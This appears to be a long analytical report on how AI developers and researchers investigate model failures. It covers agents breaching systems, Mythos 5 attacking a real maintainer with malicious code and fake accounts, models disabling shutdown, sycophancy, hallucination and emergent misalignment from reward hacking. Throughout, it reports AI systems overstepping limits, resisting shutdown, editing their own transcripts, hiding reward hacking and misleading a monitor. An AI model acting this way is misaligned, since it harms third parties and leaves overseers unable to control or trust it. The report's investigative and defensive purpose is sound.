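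The second recommendation addresses incidents that stay inside the company. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong post, calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents attacked Hugging Face, because otherwise the public would not know about the failures inside OpenAI. That is a plausible guess about what OpenAI would have disclosed. A rule on preserving data might also have saved the first message board, which OpenAI erased when it rebuilt the service.

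Lawmakers have adopted only parts of this programme. Illinois has passed a law that adds audits to the approach of California and New York, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. Assessors and auditors may find weaknesses before an incident, but this is different from giving an investigator the right to examine one afterwards.

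OpenAI opposed SB 53 before the breach but has since asked California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing the law, still listed fuller incident reports among the state's needs. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois.

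### What a complete file may leave out

Even perfect records may not explain why a model acted as it did. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, it had access to the weights, the data, the rewards and the people who had made the changes. Yet, as Ezell and colleagues point out, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company wrote that several changes that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination. This fits Cook's view that failures have several causes, but OpenAI could not tell from its records how much each change had contributed. To find out, it would have had to train versions of the model with only some of the changes.

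Another weakness of the comparison with older accidents is that an AI system may look for a way around a safeguard, which a stuck valve like the one at Three Mile Island cannot do. Engineers who work with valves can add independent barriers and multiply their failure probabilities together. If each of three such barriers fails once in 100 times, all three will fail together once in a million.

This calculation doesn't hold for an agent that looks for gaps, because it can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way through, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 5,000 have more than 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but an agent that learns from its failures should do better than this. If it can post its discovery on a message board, other agents can use it without searching for it themselves.

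Computer security specialists have faced human intruders for decades, and they have learned from break-ins without understanding how an intruder's brain works. They give each user as few permissions as possible, assume that some barrier will fail, and keep the logs where an intruder cannot reach them. AI developers can take all of these precautions. They also have an advantage over those specialists, because they own the computers their agents run on and can switch them off.

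The records themselves are harder to protect. OpenAI's agents changed parts of their own transcripts, whereas the light at Three Mile Island misled the operators because it was poorly designed. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month it reported that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Developers can also damage the evidence by accident. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers penalised models for writing about reward hacking in their chains of thought, and some models learned to hide the behaviour instead.

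Stronger sandboxes and protected logs would help regardless of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. But another thousand transcripts from the same week might not show whether the agents mainly wanted the solutions or the scorer, because most of those agents would probably have held the same false belief about the scoring. To find out, someone would have to put agents back in that situation and change that belief.

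## Finding causes by rerunning a failure under changed conditions

Engineers can look for the cause of a failure by putting the model back in the situation where it failed, with one thing changed. This is the closest equivalent in AI to the water tank at Farnborough. They usually give the model its own transcript up to a chosen moment, let it continue many times, and compare how often it fails with and without the change. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, what they changed helps cause the failure.

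In the invented billing case, the agent deleted the test in 40 of 100 runs under one instruction and in 3 of 100 under another. The usual measure of uncertainty in such a difference is its standard error:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The result is about 0.052, so the true difference probably lies between 27 and 47 percentage points. With ten runs under each instruction, the range would be about three times as wide.

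The method requires the same model, a working copy of its surroundings and enough runs. Nobody can use it on the Hugging Face breach while OpenAI keeps the research model inaccessible. An exact rerun of an attack on real people would put them in danger again, so investigators have to simulate them, and the model may notice that they aren't real. Even a successful rerun provides only a behavioural explanation. It can show that a sentence makes an agent misbehave, but not how training gave the sentence that effect.

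### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Sometimes the fault lies outside the network. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised that to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the answer.

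The third bug was in the code that picks the next word. This code keeps only the most probable words, enough to make up at least 99 per cent of the probability, and draws one at random. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. They later found that this could happen because some steps of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so the steps could rank different words first. In late August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the fact that a fast method for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

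The engineers isolated this fault in a short program that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. The bug still came and went depending on which operations had run just before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. All three faults were in human-written code, so engineers could repair them without understanding the weights. But the third bug also shows that a correct explanation can mislead, because the engineers were right about why the word vanished in 2024 and still made things worse by assuming there was nothing else to explain.

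### Palisade's shutdown tests

When the fault lies in how a model behaves, the wording of its instructions is the easiest thing to change. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown, which let them continue. In Palisade's first published results, OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign of a drive for self-preservation.

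*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes a rerun of the test in which models resisted being shut down. The original instructions told the model both to finish a set of problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. They concluded that the models had been trying to complete their task under ambiguous instructions.

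In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade's researchers replied by testing many more versions of the wording. They agreed that clear and emphatic instructions made a difference. But some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, in some cases up to 97 per cent of the time. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

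Ambiguity therefore explains the behaviour of the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, but not of every model. All of these results could occur without a goal of survival, since a model whose only goal was to finish its maths problems would also disable the shutdown. One way to tell these goals apart would be to schedule the shutdown for after the last problem, when it would stop the model from running but not from finishing the task.

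### The AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network. It had deliberately left them connected to the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* finds that in 10 of 122 runs across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Most of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

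In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model had referred to its targets as "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise.

If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When an agent's transcript grows too long, the scaffolding replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating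 that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 resumed work from each version 25 times, with another program imitating the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But the additions did not reduce how often it attacked. With all 16 in place, it attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. The sample is small, but if the true rate were below 89 per cent, the chance of this result would be about 5 per cent or less. This rules out the idea that correcting the mistake would usually have stopped the attack.

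Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they rightly find worrying. But the drop from 25 attacks to 3 is also the largest effect in the experiment. Unlike information about the victim, which changed what the model said, the direct prohibition changed what it did.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three Claude models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

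When Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated, it often gave poor reasons. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, all favouring the conclusion that let the attack continue, and they call this "motivated reasoning".

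The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing that the maintainer was real had good evidence to use and little need for bad arguments. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability can't easily explain those errors.

### Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In July, the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In the September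 assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

The company judged that the models had reasoned with bias, reading evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had acted recklessly. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published a harmful package in a public software repository and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.

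In one experiment, researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a separate, fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1 per cent of them. Part of that gap is reasonable, because the original run began with instructions describing an exercise without internet access, and the copies had not seen those instructions. But the experiment shows that the model could recognise the evidence.

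The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned that possibility in 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of runs with or without these signs. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22 per cent of runs.

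That result seems to conflict with the institute's replay, in which 16 additions made no difference. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest message from the model's tools, while the institute's additions were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found that position mattered for a different message, a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read. When it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. Without a reminder it never stopped. If this pattern holds elsewhere, developers can't rely on an agent to follow a rule it read hours ago.

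Two other models failed for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company whose name closely resembled the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The table gives the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's systems in any way, including by reading a public page.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 touched the real company's systems |
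|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The other was an unreleased research model, which had broken into an outside system after its target shut down. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, which looked like good judgement. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions for the overall chance to reach 50 per cent. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop.

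When the researchers changed the instructions to let the same model end a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns in every rerun that began at the point where the target disappeared. This is one of the most useful results in the assessment because the remedy is easy to apply. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so did not work.

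So three fairly similar incidents had different behavioural explanations. Opus 4.7 needed to know that it lacked permission, the research model needed a way out, and Mythos 5 carried on despite hints strong enough to make a careful person stop and check. A company that had investigated only one of these incidents could easily have drawn the wrong lesson for the other two.

All these reruns began partway through a transcript, so each model could see its own earlier misconduct. The reruns are therefore better evidence of why a model continued to misbehave than of why it started. Anthropic also used an AI model to classify most of the results, and advises trusting differences between conditions more than any single rate.

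The same technique exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages and actions, it flagged about half. The model's written claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor.

In October, Anthropic published its separate assessment of the British incident. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company found severe overreach and dishonesty, including the use of fake identities. This verdict was harsher than the one in September, when the company found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

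### When a model suspects a test

Both groups built simulated exercises to find out whether newer models would do the same. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent was stuck on a security task and could make progress by attacking an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

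| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
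| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how some of the low rates should be interpreted. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might well attempt it. Opus 4.8 ran out of transcript space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher than the measured one.

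Anthropic also found Mythos 5 the worst of its models in a similar exercise, in which it did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. But Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31 and 33 per cent, compared with 1 per cent or less in the institute's scenarios. The two groups counted different things, and Anthropic used a program designed to draw out bad behaviour. The ranking of Mythos 5 as the worst is fairly secure, but the rates don't reliably show how often any of these models would misbehave in ordinary use.

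A model that suspects it is being tested may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, because it thinks the victims are simulated, or behave unusually well, because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. The results can therefore make it look worse or better than it is. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that someone might be checking its conduct. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, mentioned this much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 per cent is especially hard to interpret.

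The improvement in Anthropic's models could therefore come from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic suggested in September that changes to its training were responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment. On the evidence of the replays alone, their caution is justified, because a model would behave well in a simulation under either explanation.

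Dismissing bad behaviour for the same reason would be a mistake, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it is often wrong. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated while it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models expressed such suspicions in 0.76 per cent of non-test internal traffic.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

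Most of the evidence about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic, which chose the experiments and drew the conclusions. But it released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, and in September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees give it confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Järviniemi and colleagues are also giving METR the transcripts of the British incident.

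These terms are much better than the six days Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, about a month after the first eight weeks would have ended.

An outside check would be especially valuable for the search that found the incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The company reports finding no other case as severe, but it relied on its own model to read the transcripts.

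### A simulated version of the Hugging Face breach

None of these reruns tested the influence of other agents, which investigators suggested as one cause of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic came closer with a simplified simulation of the breach. It gave agents a task they could not complete honestly and let them find a message board with notes from other agents on how to attack Hugging Face. None of the company's production models attacked, including Mythos 5. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

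Being able to read such notes was therefore not enough to draw the production models into an attack. But the simulation is weak evidence about how much the board mattered in July. Anthropic does not compare the same agents with and without the board, which would be necessary to measure its influence. Reading old notes is also different from receiving a deadline from another agent, as at least one of OpenAI's agents did.

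## Tracing a failure back to training

Researchers have three main ways to look for a failure's cause in training, which reruns cannot reveal. They can search past training runs for the behaviour, estimate which training examples influenced an answer, or retrain the model with one part of the training removed.

### Searching, estimating and retraining

OpenAI searched its training runs after the Hugging Face breach and found that some had rewarded similar conduct. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless search in more detail. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen a playful personality called Nerdy received 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about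 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

(0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to favour outputs that mentioned them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. As goblins became more common in training under the Nerdy prompt, they also became more common without it, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees soon noticed goblins in that model too.

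The comparison within tasks is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but weaker evidence that the reward explains the goblins in every later model, because OpenAI does not report training the same model without that reward.

The second method uses an influence function, a formula that estimates how the loss on a particular answer would change if developers removed one training example and trained again. For a model with a single weight, the estimate is

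change in loss ≈ (a × b) / (n × λ)

Here a is how fast the loss on the answer changes as the weight rises, b is the same rate for the training example, n is the number of training examples, and λ is the curvature of the training loss. If a and b have the same sign, training on the example also made the answer more likely, so removing it should make the answer less likely.

In a real model, a and b become lists with an entry for every weight, and λ becomes a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that table would need a billion billion entries, so researchers use rough approximations of it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that.

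Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence estimates on small language models. To confirm that a model had learned a grammatical pattern or fact from the training sentences that contained it, they removed all those sentences and trained a second model on the rest. They then checked whether the influence estimates for the first model picked out the same sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

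Retraining a model with one ingredient changed and the rest kept the same is the only controlled test of what caused a failure. Searching the training data finds things that accompanied the behaviour, and an influence function predicts the result of retraining without doing it.

Retraining is expensive because developers must train another model to answer each question. Testing each example separately would take as many training runs as there are examples. If developers suspect k ingredients that might act in combination, they need up to 2ᵏ versions, and they should train each version more than once because training is partly random. For the largest models, even one extra pretraining run may be too expensive. Retraining takes much less compute if the suspected ingredient was added after pretraining, because developers can restart from the saved pretrained weights.

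### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, a GPT-4o update that changed only the later stages of training made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, lists changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had also seen memory worsen the flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

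Some invented numbers show how an extra reward could do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks make up a share c of the total reward, the two answers score

honest: 0.7 − 0.2c

flattering: 0.5 + 0.4c

The flattering answer beats the honest one only when c is above one third. Two changes that each raised c by a fifth would therefore cause harm only when combined.

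OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its pre-release tests did not include one for flattery, and the results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had started to reward, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

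Willison (2025), a software developer, found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair for the organisational explanation, in which OpenAI identified a missing test and a warning it had overruled. The training explanation is much less certain. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and reported no retraining to check it. A full check of just the three changes it named would have required about six more models, because the changes can be combined in eight ways and the old and new models covered roughly two of them.

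### Why models invent birthdays

OpenAI's researchers have a firmer explanation for another common failure, hallucination, in which language models confidently state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

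Their explanation concerns facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date in training can only guess. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has seen belong to species that appeared only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how often the model will encounter facts it has never seen.

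Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them whose fact appears in no other statement, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, or mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which pretraining tends to keep small.

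Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then s is 0.2. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.0055, and the third is about 0.0146. If δ is zero,

error rate ≥ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

The model will give a wrong birthday at least 18 per cent of the time if people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. With more data, this lower bound rises towards 19.5 per cent, which Kalai and colleagues round to 20. They also prove that a well-calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20 per cent, so the bound cannot be raised much.

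The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining. A developer can avoid these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but common tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for that answer. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess can only help. They propose stating a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs nine points, a model that is right with probability p should guess only when

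p − 9(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 0.9.

The bound rules nothing out for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 2. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) includes an error term that grows with the training corpus, so it also rules nothing out when the corpus is large enough. Both versions predict a rate without identifying which birthdays the model will get wrong. The model may remember the dates it saw once, since the bounds use them only to estimate how many it never saw.

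Even so, this explanation is much better than the one for GPT-4o because developers can test it. They can count the single mentions before training begins. If a well-calibrated model then made hardly any errors on facts of this kind, they would know that the theory's assumptions did not fit.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

The effects of training are easier to test when the training is short, as in fine-tuning, a round of extra training that often uses a small dataset. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw but did not mention it. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

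The researchers found the behaviour by accident. No theory of training had led them to expect it, and a developer who tested only the model's code would have missed it. The experiments linking the behaviour to the training data came afterwards.

Betley and colleagues found no misalignment in a control model trained on secure code, or in another trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This suggested that training on insecure code causes misalignment only when the training examples show the model slipping flaws into code for users who had not asked for them.

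That second control now looks less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found that it gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the training prompts, for instance by stating an educational purpose. The users' requests apparently limited where the misalignment appeared without preventing it.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the better guide to how widely the misalignment had spread.

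Other researchers have reproduced the effect, including with other kinds of data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. They got a similar result from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. In that case the model received only scores, so it could not have copied the misaligned behavior from example answers. They also looked for the cause in the model's activations, which is a separate kind of evidence.

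Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result on GPT-4o, but their results for open models were mixed. They trained each of 12 models on insecure code twice, with different random choices, and compared the results with a version of the same model trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. A developer who retrained one of those three on insecure code only once could have concluded either that the code made the model misaligned or that it did not.

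The researchers also saved copies of the models during training, and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. The timing therefore gave them a way to prevent the misalignment in most of these runs, though they could not fully explain why it appeared.

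Influence functions have been better at finding the training examples behind a failure than at explaining why those examples cause it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence functions to select examples that made models more or less misaligned, and confirmed the effect by training on them. But it found no convincing account of what the most harmful examples had in common. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, yet choosing examples for those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence score. The highest- and lowest-scoring examples also differed from model to model.

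### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on its own programming tasks also showed misalignment on unrelated tests.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design of the experiment by Anthropic's researchers. They first told the model about some hacks in its prompt or trained it on invented documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts. One hack stops the program early with a code that means success. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks where the hacks worked, and tested it on other matters.

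Anthropic also changed the model's instructions during this training. According to The Decoder, models encouraged to hack ended up the least misaligned, and those warned against it ended up the most misaligned. Researchers call the permissive wording inoculation prompting. A plausible reason for the effect is that a model rewarded for cheating after a warning also learns to disobey, while a model with permission learns only to cheat. Anthropic says it already uses the technique when training Claude, in case it fails to detect some hacks.

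This is strong evidence about the cause, because Anthropic trained models under different instructions and compared the results. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly without Claude's weights and Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried a version of it on four open models. Two learned to hack from the invented documents alone. In four training runs, the rate of misaligned behaviour averaged between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent across the tests. Much of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rates ranged from 15 to 65 per cent.

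They also trained control models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. The larger of the two models had clearly become more misaligned than its control. The result for the smaller one was less certain because its control had also become more misaligned. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Some of the harm may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

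The reworded instruction did not clearly help in this replication. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on one model, with a single training run for each, and inoculation prompts produced the highest rates on two of the tests. However, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which used four or five runs in each condition, reports that reward hacking increased misalignment and that both inoculation prompting and making the tasks harder to cheat reduced it. The repeated runs make this the better evidence on the instruction, though it doesn't show how the models would behave in unfamiliar situations.

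Reward hacking does not always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to hack real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face breach is that cheating rewarded in training carried over to cheating in an evaluation, which is a smaller generalization than the one Anthropic studied. These experiments make that explanation more believable, but they can't show that it happened in OpenAI's research model.

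### Explanations after the event and forecasts before it

A sceptic could reply that developers came up with nearly all of these explanations after seeing the failure, and that anyone who knows a model has gone wrong can find something suspicious in its training. This is a serious objection to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, because the explanation based on users' clicks would have sounded just as convincing if the memory feature alone had caused the flattery.

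The objection has less force against the experiments on insecure code, because their controls could have contradicted the explanation. If the model trained on secure code had also turned malicious, Betley and colleagues could not have blamed the insecure code. A late explanation can still pass a fair test, as the one for the Comet did in the water tank. But it doesn't help the people harmed by the first failure, and a team that finds an important effect by accident has reason to worry that it has missed others.

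In 2026, researchers began trying to predict such failures from the training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a set of training examples and added the result to its activations while it answered questions. They used its answers to forecast what fine-tuning on those examples would do. The examples seemed harmless but carried hidden preferences. In one test, a model named the panda as its favourite animal 13.4 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 30 per cent after, and the forecast was 25.8 per cent.

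Other forecasts were poor. The method predicted a rate of 22 per cent for Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader, but the actual rate was 98.4 per cent. It predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83 per cent for New York as a favourite place, but the rate fell to 3.4 per cent. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result as their prediction. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which strength to choose, so the successful forecasts are less impressive than they look.

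Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a stricter test. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Their forecaster had to estimate the probability that a given dataset would make a given failure significantly more common in a given model. It used four pieces of information:

- how often that kind of failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
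- how strongly the dataset encouraged that failure, according to an AI model that read samples of it
- how strongly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour in general
- how often the model already failed in that way

Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster to results from weaker models, then tested it on the five strongest models and on datasets it had not seen. Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it did not, the forecaster assigned the higher probability to the first about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Leading AI models that made predictions after only reading examples from the dataset scored between 48 and 65 per cent.

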